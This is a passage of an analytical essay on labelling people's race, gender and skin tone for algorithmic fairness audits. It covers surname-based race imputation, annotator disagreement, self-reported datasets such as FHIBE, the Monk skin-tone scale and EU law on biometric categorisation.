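The objection implies that societies may have to accept some entrenchment of categories to detect discrimination, which bears on the conclusion. The first premise still holds, since labelling a person is social categorisation whatever the purpose.

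### Race from a surname and an address

When nobody has recorded people's race, auditors sometimes estimate it. A common method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with census figures on where people live:

probability of a race = (share of people with the surname who are of that race × share of people of that race who live in the area) / (the same product, added up over all races)

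Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. A borrower with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and area proportions for each group gives a ratio of 3 to 1, so the borrower has a 75% probability of being Black.

In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator of consumer lending, used imputed race to detect racial disparities in car loans. Critics, including Arthur Baines and Marsha Courchane in a 2014 report on the car finance market, attacked the method as statistically invalid. Dong and Wang describe the critics as companies and political actors who wanted to weaken the regulator and the legal basis of anti-discrimination law. That may be so, but the critics' motives don't show whether their criticism is right, and the method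 can certainly go wrong.

Suppose that every borrower is either Black or White. Based on surnames and addresses, 1,000 borrowers each have a 75% probability of being Black, and they pay $550 in extra interest on average. Another 1,000 have a 25% probability and pay $450 on average. An auditor who labels everyone in the first group Black and everyone in the second White will find a gap of $100. But both groups are mixed, which dilutes the difference. If lenders charge every Black borrower $600 and every White borrower $400, the group averages are still $550 and $450, but the real gap is $200, twice what the auditor found.

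Keeping the probabilities avoids this mistake. A rise of 50 percentage points in the probability of being Black goes with a rise of $100, so 100 points should go with $200, the true figure. Dong and Wang recommend working with probabilities and cite studies in which doing so brought estimates closer to those based on people's own answers.

The same averages could also arise if lenders charged everyone in the first group's neighbourhoods $550 and everyone elsewhere $450, whatever their race. Black borrowers would then pay $50 more on average, because more of them live where loans are expensive, but nobody would pay more than a neighbour of another race, and the estimate of $200 would be wrong. An auditor could check for this by comparing people in the same area who have different surnames, or by asking a sample of borrowers for their race. The critics could therefore have been right about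 a particular estimate without having shown that regulators should stop making such estimates.

Another limitation of the census tables is that they mostly reflect how people describe themselves, whereas a car dealer who arranges a loan reacts to the customer's perceived race. The difference probably matters little for Black and White customers, since observers in the US health survey nearly always agreed with them about their race. It could matter a great deal for Pacific Islanders, because the observers usually classified them differently from how they classified themselves.

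### Which kind of race to record

In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers have treated "race" as one variable when it is several. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black and white defendants received high scores at different rates, and the dispute that followed is probably the best known in research on fair algorithms.

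The data came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which recorded defendants as Black, White, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the county assigned these categories, and he did not know. US police records may contain a person's own answer, an entry copied from another record or an officer's impression. ProPublica may therefore have measured how the program scored people who call themselves Black, or people whom officials consider Black. This ambiguity is unlikely to overturn a comparison between Black and white defendants, because observers often agree with how people in those groups identify themselves, but it would make figures for Hispanic defendants much less certain.

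Hanna and colleagues adapt the sociologist Wendy Roth's list of the dimensions of race. The last column of the table adds invented entries for the Balochi sportsman, on the assumption that he lives in Britain.

| Dimension | How to record it | What it suits | The sportsman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | An open question | Voting, social networks | "Baloch" |
| Self-classification | A form with fixed options | Disease rates, population change | Asian |
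| Observed race, from appearance | An observer's first impression | Racial profiling, treatment in public places | White to some, South Asian to others |
| Observed race, from interaction | An observer's impression after hearing a name or accent | Discrimination in jobs and housing | Pakistani |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination | "Asian" |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, eye colour and so on | Discrimination, economic inequality | A point on a skin-tone scale |

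On this account, the dimension to record depends on the purpose. A study of police stops needs observed race, while disease rates need self-classification, largely because the population figures come from forms people fill in themselves. Suppose 10,000 people identify as Pacific Islanders and 100 of them die in a year, a rate of 1%. If officials filling in death certificates recognise only 35 of the dead as Pacific Islanders, the rate will appear to be 0.35%, and a group with a serious health problem could seem unusually healthy.

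The advice is sound but harder to follow than it looks in the table, because one institution can need several dimensions. A hospital that compares disease rates should use the race patients report for themselves, but one that wants to know whether its staff treat Black patients worse should also record how staff see them. And a dataset built for one purpose can easily end up being used for another. Hanna and colleagues add that a computer vision system has access only to people's appearance. A race label an annotator attaches to a photograph is therefore much better suited to a study of profiling than to a study of health or voting.

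Hanna and colleagues also reject Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes's proposal to replace racial categories with "race-like" groups that an algorithm forms from patterns of segregation, such as in housing. They argue that people sort one another by race, so an auditor who measures something else will miss part of what happens. Groups that fit housing might not fit courts or schools, and the public would probably read them as races anyway, as customers of DNA ancestry tests do with their results. Andrew Smart, one of the paper's four authors, later led *Discipline and Label*. The critics who object most to treating racial categories as natural still accept their use in audits.

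### Illegitimate labels and valid measurements

Many researchers condemn software that predicts gender, while others in the same field use it to find discrimination. Dong and Wang think both groups can be right, and their argument depends on three distinctions.

One distinction is between prediction and imputation. Prediction means inferring someone's gender from anything, such as a face or a name. Imputation is prediction by a user who wants to describe or audit something and draws conclusions only about groups or about how an institution should change. The same software can do both. The surname method, for example, was developed to study racial disparities in health care, but a company could use it to choose which individuals see an advertisement.

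Another distinction is between legitimacy and validity. Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender and have others respect it. By this standard, every prediction is illegitimate to some degree. A wrong prediction misgenders someone, and even a correct one rests on the assumption that outsiders can determine a person's gender. Predictions also reinforce norms about how men and women look, and usually leave out anyone who is neither. Dong and Wang think an illegitimate prediction can still be justified. They compare it to infringing a right, which is a violation only if it is unjustified.

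A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. An oppressive state's classification of a minority could be perfectly accurate, and therefore valid, but still have no legitimate authority.

The third distinction, from the writer Julia Serano, is between traditional sexism, which favours men and masculinity over women and femininity, and oppositional sexism, which targets people who depart from gender norms, such as transgender people. Traditional sexism often depends on how others perceive someone. A man who harasses women in the street may also harass a non-binary person he takes for a woman. Researchers can therefore use labels for perceived gender to measure this kind of discrimination, even though the labels don't record how people identify.

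Dong and Wang illustrate the result with four ways of measuring gender disparities at work:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate** | People's own answers, to measure the pay gap | People's own answers, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
| **Illegitimate** | Gender imputed from online photographs, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | Gender imputed from online photographs, to measure the pay gap |

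Validity is less clear-cut than the table suggests. American women earned 85% of what men earned in 2024. If gender labels based on photographs were wrong for 2% of women and 2% of men, and the two groups were the same size, the measured figure would be about 85.6%, which is close enough for most purposes. But the errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Face software has misclassified Black women more often than others, so a pay gap for Black women measured this way would be much less reliable.

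Validity also isn't fully separate from legitimacy. Dong and Wang's tests of validity include whether a measurement's consequences are acceptable. If using gender labels encourages people to think that gender is visible in a face, that counts against the measurement's validity as well as its legitimacy. The argument works best if validity means only accuracy for a stated purpose and the harms are weighed separately.

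Dong and Wang would allow imputation only if it brings a benefit that auditors can't get by other reasonable means, such as linking records to people's own answers. Finding a disparity doesn't count as a benefit if nobody acts on it. They also want auditors to define gender as narrowly as the task allows, for instance as the gender that recruiters would infer from a résumé, and to report results only for groups.

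### Films and names

Dong and Wang apply this to three kinds of audit. The audit of generated images raises separate questions about people who don't exist. In the film studies they discuss, researchers ran a gender classifier on the faces in each frame to compare the screen time of men and women. These actors are real, so the software can misgender them. The classifier also measures audience perception poorly, because viewers hear voices and notice whether other characters say "he" or "she". One study included the label "androgynous", but used it both for frames that showed more than one gender and for frames where the model was unsure, so the label can't be used to count androgynous characters.

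Dong and Wang suggest that it would probably be more valid to identify the actors with face recognition, then look up their biographies or the descriptions of their characters. This replaces a guess about gender with software that identifies individuals, which seems tolerable for actors whose names are in the credits but could be much more dangerous in other settings.

Names are harder to judge because they suggest different things to different readers. People may assume a woman called Alex is a man until they meet her. "Juan" is a man's name in Spanish, but it is also the romanised form of a character common in Chinese women's names. Vagrant Gautam and colleagues argued in 2024 that nobody should infer the gender of real people from their names. Dong and Wang agree that the practice is illegitimate, but think it can yield valid measurements if the auditor claims only to know what gender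 a written name suggests to a particular kind of reader.

Résumé experiments come closest to meeting this condition. In a well-known 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to real employers and varied only the names. The applicants did not exist, so the employers' impressions of the names were what mattered, and nobody could be misgendered. Dong and Wang recommend asking recruiters what the names suggest to them, which would work better than using a list of babies' names or asking a general crowd of annotators.

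### Perceived by whom?

Dong and Wang raise this question in a footnote and answer that the relevant perception is often that of the person who might be discriminating. This matters because auditors usually measure somebody else's perception. Suppose a recruiter in Birmingham takes the Balochi sportsman for South Asian and rejects him for that reason, but the annotators label him White. The audit will count him as a White applicant who didn't get the job. As with the car loans, such errors tend to make the gap look smaller than it is.

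Auditors can avoid the problem if the decision-makers recorded the identity they perceived, as police officers did in the traffic stops Gera and Pierson studied. Otherwise, auditors can recruit annotators who resemble the decision-makers. Dong and Wang point out that structural discrimination is widespread by definition, so many people's perceptions matter, and a broad sample of annotators may be a reasonable substitute for the decision-makers.

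Many automated systems, however, do not perceive the people they assess. Andrus and Villeneuve mention a hiring tool that Amazon scrapped after it penalised résumés listing organisations such as Women Who Code. A woman called Alex who listed that group would have been penalised even if her name looked masculine. An auditor counting the people such a tool harms should preferably know how applicants identify themselves, and perceived gender is only a rough substitute. The case for perceived labels is therefore stronger for human recruiters and software that analyses faces than for software that processes text or financial records.

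Labels with only two genders also hide non-binary people, and so can hide discrimination against them. Suppose a company has 480 male, 480 female and 40 non-binary applicants. It interviews a quarter of the men and a quarter of the women, but only two of the non-binary applicants. An auditor then infers everyone's gender from photographs, labelling half of the non-binary applicants male and half female, with one interviewee in each half. The audit counts 121 interviews for 500 "men" and 121 for 500 "women", so it finds equal interview rates, although non-binary applicants were only a fifth as likely as the others to get an interview.

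Dong and Wang accept that imputation is unsuitable for measuring oppositional sexism and call for other methods. One possibility, which they take from earlier work by Scheuerman and colleagues, is to record visible signs that someone departs from gender norms, since people can face hostility for this whether or not they are transgender. But the objection that discrimination can't be counted without labels also applies to oppositional sexism. A company could cite the two-label audit as evidence that it doesn't discriminate by gender, and the people it treats worst would have no figures with which to dispute this.

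### People who do not exist

In audits of image generators, annotators label the race and gender of the generated people. Dong and Wang find this case the least troubling. A generated figure can't be misgendered, because its only gender is the one viewers perceive. Labelling its gender still reinforces ideas about how men and women look.

Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, had five image generators draw chief executives, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. Each generator made ten pictures for each job from a plain request and ten more from a request for diversity. At least two of four annotators looked at each picture and recorded whether the figure looked male or female, and whether it looked Asian, Black or White. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for gender and 0.74 for race, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

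The image generator Stable Diffusion XL Turbo produced only White nurses when the prompt didn't mention diversity and only Black nurses when it asked for diversity. Reporting this result requires some way of labelling who looks Black.

But the list of races also affected what the audit could find. The annotators gave some figures other labels, such as Latino and Middle Eastern, and the team left these out of the results because there were so few. When given the request for diversity, another generator, FLUX, produced nurses whom the team reported as 17% Asian and 83% White. With at most ten pictures, those percentages are possible only if six were counted. At least some of the four missing pictures probably showed nurses with the rarer labels. If so, the audit left out some of the diversity it was meant to measure.

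High agreement doesn't remove this problem. In *SynPAIN*, two annotators agreed on race at a kappa of 0.92, and they matched the intended race for 93.0% and 90.5% of the faces. The researchers had assigned the intended race according to the nationality in their request, such as "Nigerian" for Black or "Spanish" for White. The annotators and the generator may simply share an idea of how Nigerians look. The generator also drew some groups with little variety. By a face recognition measure, 5.7% of pairs of East Asian women were extremely similar, compared with 0.3% of pairs of White men. Typical faces are easy to agree on, as Khan and Fu found when they used classifiers on photographs of real people.

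A label on an invented person is probably best judged by whether it matches what viewers see. The harm such an audit looks for is that the public keeps seeing chief executives as white men, so the audit needs to measure viewers' perceptions, and annotators are a sample of viewers. Auditors therefore have a good reason not to merge annotators' answers. Suppose that 60% of viewers would see each of ten generated executives as White and 40% would see each one as Latino. A large panel's majority vote would record ten White executives, whereas viewers would see six on average. Agreement between two colleagues can't reveal this split, because they may not see what the wider public sees.

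Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, found a way to avoid labelling each figure. They had OpenAI's video generator Sora make 30 videos for each of various jobs, and 30 for each of several groups, such as African Americans and European Americans. The image model CLIP turned every video into a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how similar any two videos were:

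score of a video = average similarity to the videos of one group − average similarity to the videos of the other group

A positive score means that the video looks more like the first group. Across 17 jobs, the gender scores closely followed the percentage of workers who are men (a correlation of 0.93), and the race scores followed the percentage who are White (0.83). Human annotators agreed with the direction of the significant associations. Adding an instruction to avoid bias moved the videos towards women and Black people, even for janitors and postal workers, whom Sora already associated with Black people.

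The method still relies on identity categories, even though nobody had to decide whether a particular janitor looked Black. The researchers chose two races and two genders, Sora's depiction of African American faces became the standard of comparison, and CLIP compared faces using associations learned from the public's captions. A Black engineer who looked unlike Sora's typical depiction of an African American would count as less Black. The method avoids judging individuals, which is an advantage with pictures of real people, but with invented people it mostly makes the judgement harder to see.

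### What EU law allows

*Article 5* (2024) lists the practices forbidden by the European Union's AI Act. It bans AI systems that categorise individuals from biometric data, such as faces, to work out their race, sexuality, sex life, trade union membership, or political, religious or philosophical beliefs. Gender and age are not among these characteristics. The ban has applied since February 2025, but it does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets".

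A shopping website in the EU therefore can't run a race classifier on the sportsman's profile picture to choose which offers to show him. A requester with a lawfully acquired set of portraits can still use a model to label them by race. The ban applies only to AI systems, so it doesn't cover human annotators. Labelling invented faces should also fall outside the ban, because it protects "natural persons".

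According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the ban allow, for example, labelling data so that a hiring algorithm doesn't disadvantage an ethnic group. They also allow sorting people by skin colour and estimating the ethnic make-up of a crowd without singling anyone out. Allowing sorting by skin colour helps auditors, who often need to record skin tone, but it looks like a weak point because a company could sort its customers this way and get much the same result as sorting them by race.

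An auditor in the EU must also comply with data protection law, which prohibits processing sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. Sex doesn't count as sensitive data, so it is legally easier to audit a system for sexism against women than for racism. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, broadened the exception for detecting bias. Previously it covered only the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Now it also covers the companies that use those systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

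The processing must be "strictly necessary". The Council and Parliament insisted on this phrase after the Commission had proposed a weaker test, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A company must protect the data, restrict access to them, keep them from other parties and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

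This partly addresses Smart and colleagues' concern, because labels that a company has to delete can't circulate for years as ground truth, as FairFace's have. But the company also can't pass the data on, so outside researchers can't check its audit.

EU law also requires little bias testing so far. The new rules do not require ordinary AI systems to be tested for bias, and they postponed the requirement to examine high-risk systems until December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in hiring, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

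Companies must also show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't be enough. Synthetic faces may well be enough to test a program like FaceReader, which analyses only the picture. Synthetic data would be little help in finding out whether a lender overcharges Black customers, because invented borrowers have no real loans to check.

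## Other ways of recording identity

Auditors who want to know how a lender treats Black customers need labels for real people, but those labels don't have to be strangers' guesses. Auditors can ask the people themselves, record skin tone instead of race, keep every annotator's answer, have a program look for groups, or record nothing. Smart and colleagues object to the usual practice of having strangers assign labels because labelling a person is social categorisation, others impose the categories, models automate the judgement, and the systems then keep the categories fixed. Each alternative addresses some of these objections but not others.

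### Asking the people in the pictures

Meta, which owns Facebook, has released two datasets in which people described themselves. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) presents the first, for which paid actors chatted on camera and gave their own age and gender. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, which covers more countries and more questions, all optional. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), for which people submitted photographs of themselves.

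| | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 10,318 photographs |
| Where | Five US cities | Seven countries | 81 countries and areas |
| Self-reported identity | Age, gender | Age, gender, disability and others | Age, pronouns, ancestry and others |
| Who judged skin tone | Eight annotators | Trained annotators | The people themselves |
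| May developers train models on it? | No | Yes, but not on labels such as age and gender | Only to detect or reduce bias |

When people choose their own category, it is still social categorisation, but no stranger assigns the label. The second premise still partly holds, because a form has a label list too. Participants in the first Meta dataset could choose "Male", "Female" or "Other". Only 0.1% of them, about three people, chose "Other", which is too few for an auditor to measure how a system treats that group. Hazirbas and colleagues concede that the list is too simple.

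FHIBE has a better list, with six pronoun categories and 20 ancestry subregions. Xiang and colleagues asked for pronouns because people usually share them more openly than their gender identity, and for ancestry because racial categories differ between countries. Participants could give more than one ancestry, and could type their own answer where the options did not fit. To protect participants' privacy, Sony publishes typed answers only as "Not Listed". If the Balochi sportsman typed "Baloch", he would appear in the public record under the same label as everyone else who typed an answer.

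Sony blocks the third premise by contract. According to Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, users may not train ordinary models on the pictures, try to predict anyone's race or gender from them, or use FHIBE to evaluate tools for "biometric categorisation". Read literally, the last restriction rules out an audit of Amazon's gender predictions, which would be one of the most useful audits. But Xiang and colleagues did test how the image model CLIP guesses gender, and found that it often misgendered men with long hair, so it is unclear which evaluations the contract allows.

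Sony also partly addresses the fourth premise by having participants give their pronouns separately for each picture, so the data can record a change between two photographs. If a participant withdraws, Sony removes their data within 30 days and tells the dataset's users to delete the old copy. Withdrawal doesn't affect existing models or publications.

Collecting data this way is expensive. Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and published 10,318 of them, or about $30 per published picture. That excludes roughly $450,000 of fixed costs and the time of 25 staff. At $30 a picture, a collection as large as FairFace would cost over $3 million.

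Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people in the pictures was 12 times that. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted fraud. They removed 3,848 pictures that someone other than the person shown might have submitted. They then searched the web for 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14. At the same rate, 50 to 60 of the others would also have pictures online, though some of these people may have submitted photographs they had already posted themselves. In a fraudulent submission, the "self-reported" ancestry comes from someone other than the person shown.

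Participants also had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China, countries under US sanctions or four US states. A Baloch man in Pakistan could therefore take part if he passed the test, but one in Iran could not.

In return, auditors learn things they could not reliably learn from annotators' guesses. For example, face detection programs did better on people who use "she" than on those who use "he". FHIBE also records hair, so Xiang and colleagues could trace part of the gap for one program, RetinaFace, to bald men. A developer who knew only about the gender gap might have collected more pictures of men instead of the pictures of bald people the program needed.

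Self-reports remain less valid where discrimination depends on how others see a person.

### Recording skin tone instead of race

Hazirbas and colleagues asked people for their age and gender, but had annotators judge their skin tone and did not record ethnicity. They argue that annotators' biases make ethnicity labels inaccurate, and that skin tone is a more general way of grouping people.

They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed in the 1970s to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. They say that three of its six types cover white skin and only one covers black skin. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people with darker skin in particular find it less inclusive than other scales. Ellis Monk, one of Smart's co-authors, designed an alternative with ten tones. Annotators see the tones as coloured swatches and choose the closest match.

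Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, tested the Monk skin tone scale. Monk, who was on the team, decided the correct tone for each of 19 people, shown in 1,515 pictures in good and bad light. Five annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then rated every picture. The median rating was within one step of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people. Within each region, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings where 1 is perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.94.

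Ratings also varied systematically between regions. In a smaller test with ten professional photographers, those in India mostly gave one person a tone from 3 to 5, and those in the United States a tone from 5 to 7. That test alone is weak evidence, because only three of its 36 comparisons (18 of the people, each in two kinds of light) showed a significant difference, and chance would produce about two. The larger study is much better evidence that region matters. For pictures of uncertain quality, Schumann and colleagues recommend ten ratings, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

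These results show that annotators can learn to use the scale as its inventor intended, but not whether Monk's own judgement is the right standard. "Within one step" is also a lenient test, since someone answering at random would pass it 28% of the time.

Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, report stricter figures. One annotator gave a Monk tone to all 3,564 people in their dataset, and two others checked 1,000 of them, 100 at each tone. On average, two annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and were within one step 88% of the time. Yet the intraclass correlation was 0.939, which Matias and colleagues call excellent. The figures fit together once the measure is written out:

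intraclass correlation = variance between people / (variance between people + variance of annotators' errors)

When people are spread evenly over ten tones, the variance in tone is 8.25, so a correlation of 0.939 implies an error variance of about 0.54. If the same annotators made errors of the same size on people spread evenly over tones 3, 4 and 5, where the variance is only 0.67, the correlation would fall to about 0.55. High agreement on a sample chosen to cover the whole scale therefore doesn't guarantee high agreement on an ordinary collection of faces, most of which have similar tones.

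Annotators' errors do less damage on a skin-tone scale than on a list of races because the tones have an order. If three annotators rate the sportsman 4, 5 and 5, the median is 5, one step from the other rating. White and South Asian have no midpoint, so a vote on race discards the outvoted answer.

A single tone on a numbered skin tone scale, such as tone 5, is probably not a social category. People don't identify as a tone 5, and landlords don't have policies about it. Skin colour is also a physical property, which an instrument can measure under controlled light.

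But Schumann and colleagues wanted annotators to judge skin tone as people perceive it socially, not to measure it as an instrument would. They chose photographers over dermatologists as experts partly because the dermatologists in a pilot tried to judge the skin under people's clothes. The team also cites studies in which political affiliation, and the race that observers inferred, changed how dark someone's skin looked to them. A tone on the ten-point scale is a measurement, but auditors tend to merge the tones into "light", "medium" and "dark". These groups come close to social categories, because many societies recognise "dark-skinned" as a kind of person and treat such people badly.

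Others still choose the scale and, except in FHIBE, apply it, so the second premise mostly holds. The third holds completely, since Matias and colleagues used their labels to train a classifier that assigns tones to new faces. The fourth is also true but does little harm here, because ten fixed swatches are useful for measuring change, provided that nobody mistakes them for ten kinds of people.

The main drawback of recording only skin tone is that it can't stand in for race. A Sardinian man and a Balochi man could have the same skin tone, but a landlord who hears their names could treat them quite differently. Xiang and colleagues found that models' results differed much more between groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry than between groups defined by only one. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because splitting a group can never shrink the gap between the best and worst results,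 and results for small groups are erratic, but the finding still counts against recording tone alone.

### Keeping every vote

Requesters can also keep the usual label list but stop merging annotators' answers. Denton and colleagues suggest publishing each annotator's response beside the final label. Sony did this for the parts of FHIBE that several annotators labelled, giving each annotator an anonymous number and including whatever they chose to disclose about themselves.

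Sixty percent of annotators would label the sportsman South Asian and 40% White. A majority vote records him as one or the other, but a requester who keeps the individual votes can preserve the split. With three votes, the closest possible split is two to one, and five votes match 60/40 exactly only 35% of the time. With 100 votes, the recorded South Asian share will usually fall between 50% and 70%. The split is far easier to preserve across a whole collection, since a thousand portraits like his with three votes each would yield about 1,800 votes for South Asian and 1,200 for White.

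An auditor can use the split in annotators' labels to calculate expected interview rates. Suppose recruiters interview 20% of the applicants they see as White and 10% of those they see as South Asian, and classify faces in the same proportions as the annotators. The sportsman's chance of an interview is then 14% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%). An auditor with only the majority label would expect 10% and would not know why men like him did better.

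The split can also come from differences between countries that an average doesn't show. If 90% of annotators in one country and 30% in another chose South Asian, and the requester hired equal numbers from both, the total would still be 60%. Publishing where annotators live would reveal such a difference, but could help someone identify them. Sony releases its annotators' country of residence only in aggregate or on request.

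Some dissenting votes are mistakes and contain no information. Smart and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which most disagreements between annotators came from hard cases, but a worker who spends three seconds on a face will sometimes press the wrong key. Requesters could estimate how often this happens by showing workers some portraits twice.

Keeping votes is cheap if the requester has already paid for them, but collecting enough to measure how annotators split on each face costs much more. Schumann and colleagues mention a cheaper method in which only some annotators judge each picture and a model predicts how each of the others would have answered, instead of predicting one answer for the whole group. Nobody had yet tested this for skin tone.

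This alternative does not affect the first three premises. Annotators still sort the sportsman into somebody else's categories, and a model can still learn to predict their votes. The alternative slightly weakens the fourth premise, because a requester can recount old votes under a new rule, but a recount cannot add votes for "Baloch" if the list did not include it.

### Groups without names

Benthall and Haynes (2019) propose forming groups from patterns of segregation instead of a list of identity categories. They do so because a designer who ignores race stops measuring racial inequality, but one who uses racial categories helps make them seem natural. Their program would look for segregation in, for example, where people live or whom they know, and leave the resulting groups unnamed. The designer would then check that a system treats the groups equally.

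The proposal avoids most of the first two premises because nobody judges a person's race or writes a list of categories. It is also the most direct answer to the fourth, since the program can form new groups whenever the patterns change. The third premise holds more strongly than before, because a program now creates the categories as well as applying them.

The method detects discrimination only where there is also segregation. Suppose a lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of White ones, and Black people make up 80% of the applicants from one district and 20% from another. The refusal rates in the two districts are 26% and 14%, so a program that has grouped applicants by district will report a gap of 12 percentage points, not the actual 20 between Black and White applicants. If Black people make up half of the applicants from each district, both districts have a refusal rate of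 20% and the program reports no gap, although the 20-point gap between Black and White applicants remains.

Benthall and Haynes could reply that they are targeting segregation, which they regard as the root of the inequality, rather than every prejudiced act. This aim is reasonable, but people also discriminate by race, as Hanna and colleagues object, so the method can supplement racial labels but not replace them.

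The method also has practical problems. Somebody has to choose which data the program uses and how many groups it forms, and these choices are less visible than a list of races. A borrower can't easily bring a legal claim based on belonging to "group 2". If the data are portraits without addresses or friendships, the program can only group people by their faces, which would turn the method back into sorting people by appearance.

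### Recording nothing

Xiang and colleagues list five options for developers who want to check a vision model for bias. Four are kinds of dataset: public ones that carry legal or ethical risks, small ones made with consent, private ones, and withdrawn ones that still circulate. The fifth is "nothing", meaning that the developer doesn't check.

If nobody records identity, none of the four premises applies to the data, but the people whom a model treats worse have no figures to show that it does.

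Hazirbas and colleagues studied a competition to detect deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered to show something false. The competition scored programs on telling real videos from fake ones, without regard to who was in them. Some test videos came from the Casual Conversations recordings, so Hazirbas and colleagues could later match 4,945 of them with labels for age, gender and skin tone. All five winning programs did worse on people with darker skin. The third-placed program was the most consistent across age, gender and lighting, which was not visible from the ranking.

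Choosing not to label people's identities mostly benefits the developer, who saves the cost of labelling and avoids the embarrassment of a bad result. Someone whose genuine video a website deletes as a fake can complain about that video, but without labels they can't show that this happens more often to people who look like them.

People are better off if their identities are not recorded when a government might use the labels to persecute a minority, or when nobody intends to act on the results. Companies can also stop selling predictions of identity, as Google and Microsoft did with gender, and still label data for their own audits.

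Auditors can often compromise by labelling a small number of volunteers. If FaceReader failed on real faces as often as in the *SynPAIN* test, an auditor with 200 Black and 200 White volunteers would expect about 23 failures among the Black volunteers and 2 among the White volunteers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Smaller differences require more volunteers, and reliably detecting one between 3% and 2% would take almost 4,000 people in each group.

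### Whether better practice is enough

Some researchers want models to replace annotators, to save money and to avoid having to decide whose judgement counts. Smart and colleagues reject this on social and political rather than technical grounds.

Part of their case is strong. A model that labels people has to get its categories from somewhere. When Girrbach and colleagues had models label LAION-400M, they combined the race categories of earlier datasets, including FairFace, so a list that two researchers drew up by 2019 helped sort 200 million more people. Replacing annotators with models also takes work from people who need it and leaves all the authority with the requester.

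The rejection goes too far as a general rule, though. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier came close to human judgement, and human labelling would have cost far more. At the 1.2 cents a judgement that Mechanical Turk workers earned in the 2020 labelling job, one label per person would have cost $2.4 million. Without the classifier, there would realistically have been no audit, and nobody would have learned how often captions about crime accompany pictures of people who look Middle Eastern.

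Denton and colleagues represent the view that careful requesters can solve most of the problem. They advise requesters to consider whether people from different backgrounds would answer differently, give workers a channel for feedback, pay them fairly, and publish the make-up of the annotator pool. Smart and colleagues themselves suggest interviewing teams of annotators about what a category means. None of this needs a new law, and FHIBE is good evidence that a company can do much of it. Its datasheet discloses an unusual amount, including the English test and the excluded states.

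But documentation mainly helps the people who read it. The sportsman could learn from the datasheet how Sony chose its ancestry categories, and could withdraw if he had taken part. He could not add a category, and better instructions would not let him do so either.

Smart and colleagues are much vaguer about the political remedy, and don't name an institution that should act or a rule it should adopt. They want requesters to treat annotators as full human beings and annotation as "deep work", and they call for research on the global inequality that makes the work so cheap. They also treat the interests of annotators and of the people in the pictures as closely connected, although these can conflict, since letting people label themselves gives them control but takes work away from annotators.

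Better practice is probably enough when a requester would gladly correct a mistake, such as leaving out a "can't tell" option. When the requester benefits from the existing categories, as Facebook may have done when it stored two genders for its advertisers, people outside the company also need some power over it. They sometimes get such power through ordinary politics, as when Americans of Middle Eastern descent obtained a census category after public consultation.

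FHIBE depends partly on politics. Xiang and colleagues designed its consent process to comply with laws such as the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people the right to withdraw consent. Sony extended that right to every participant, including those in countries where no law required it.
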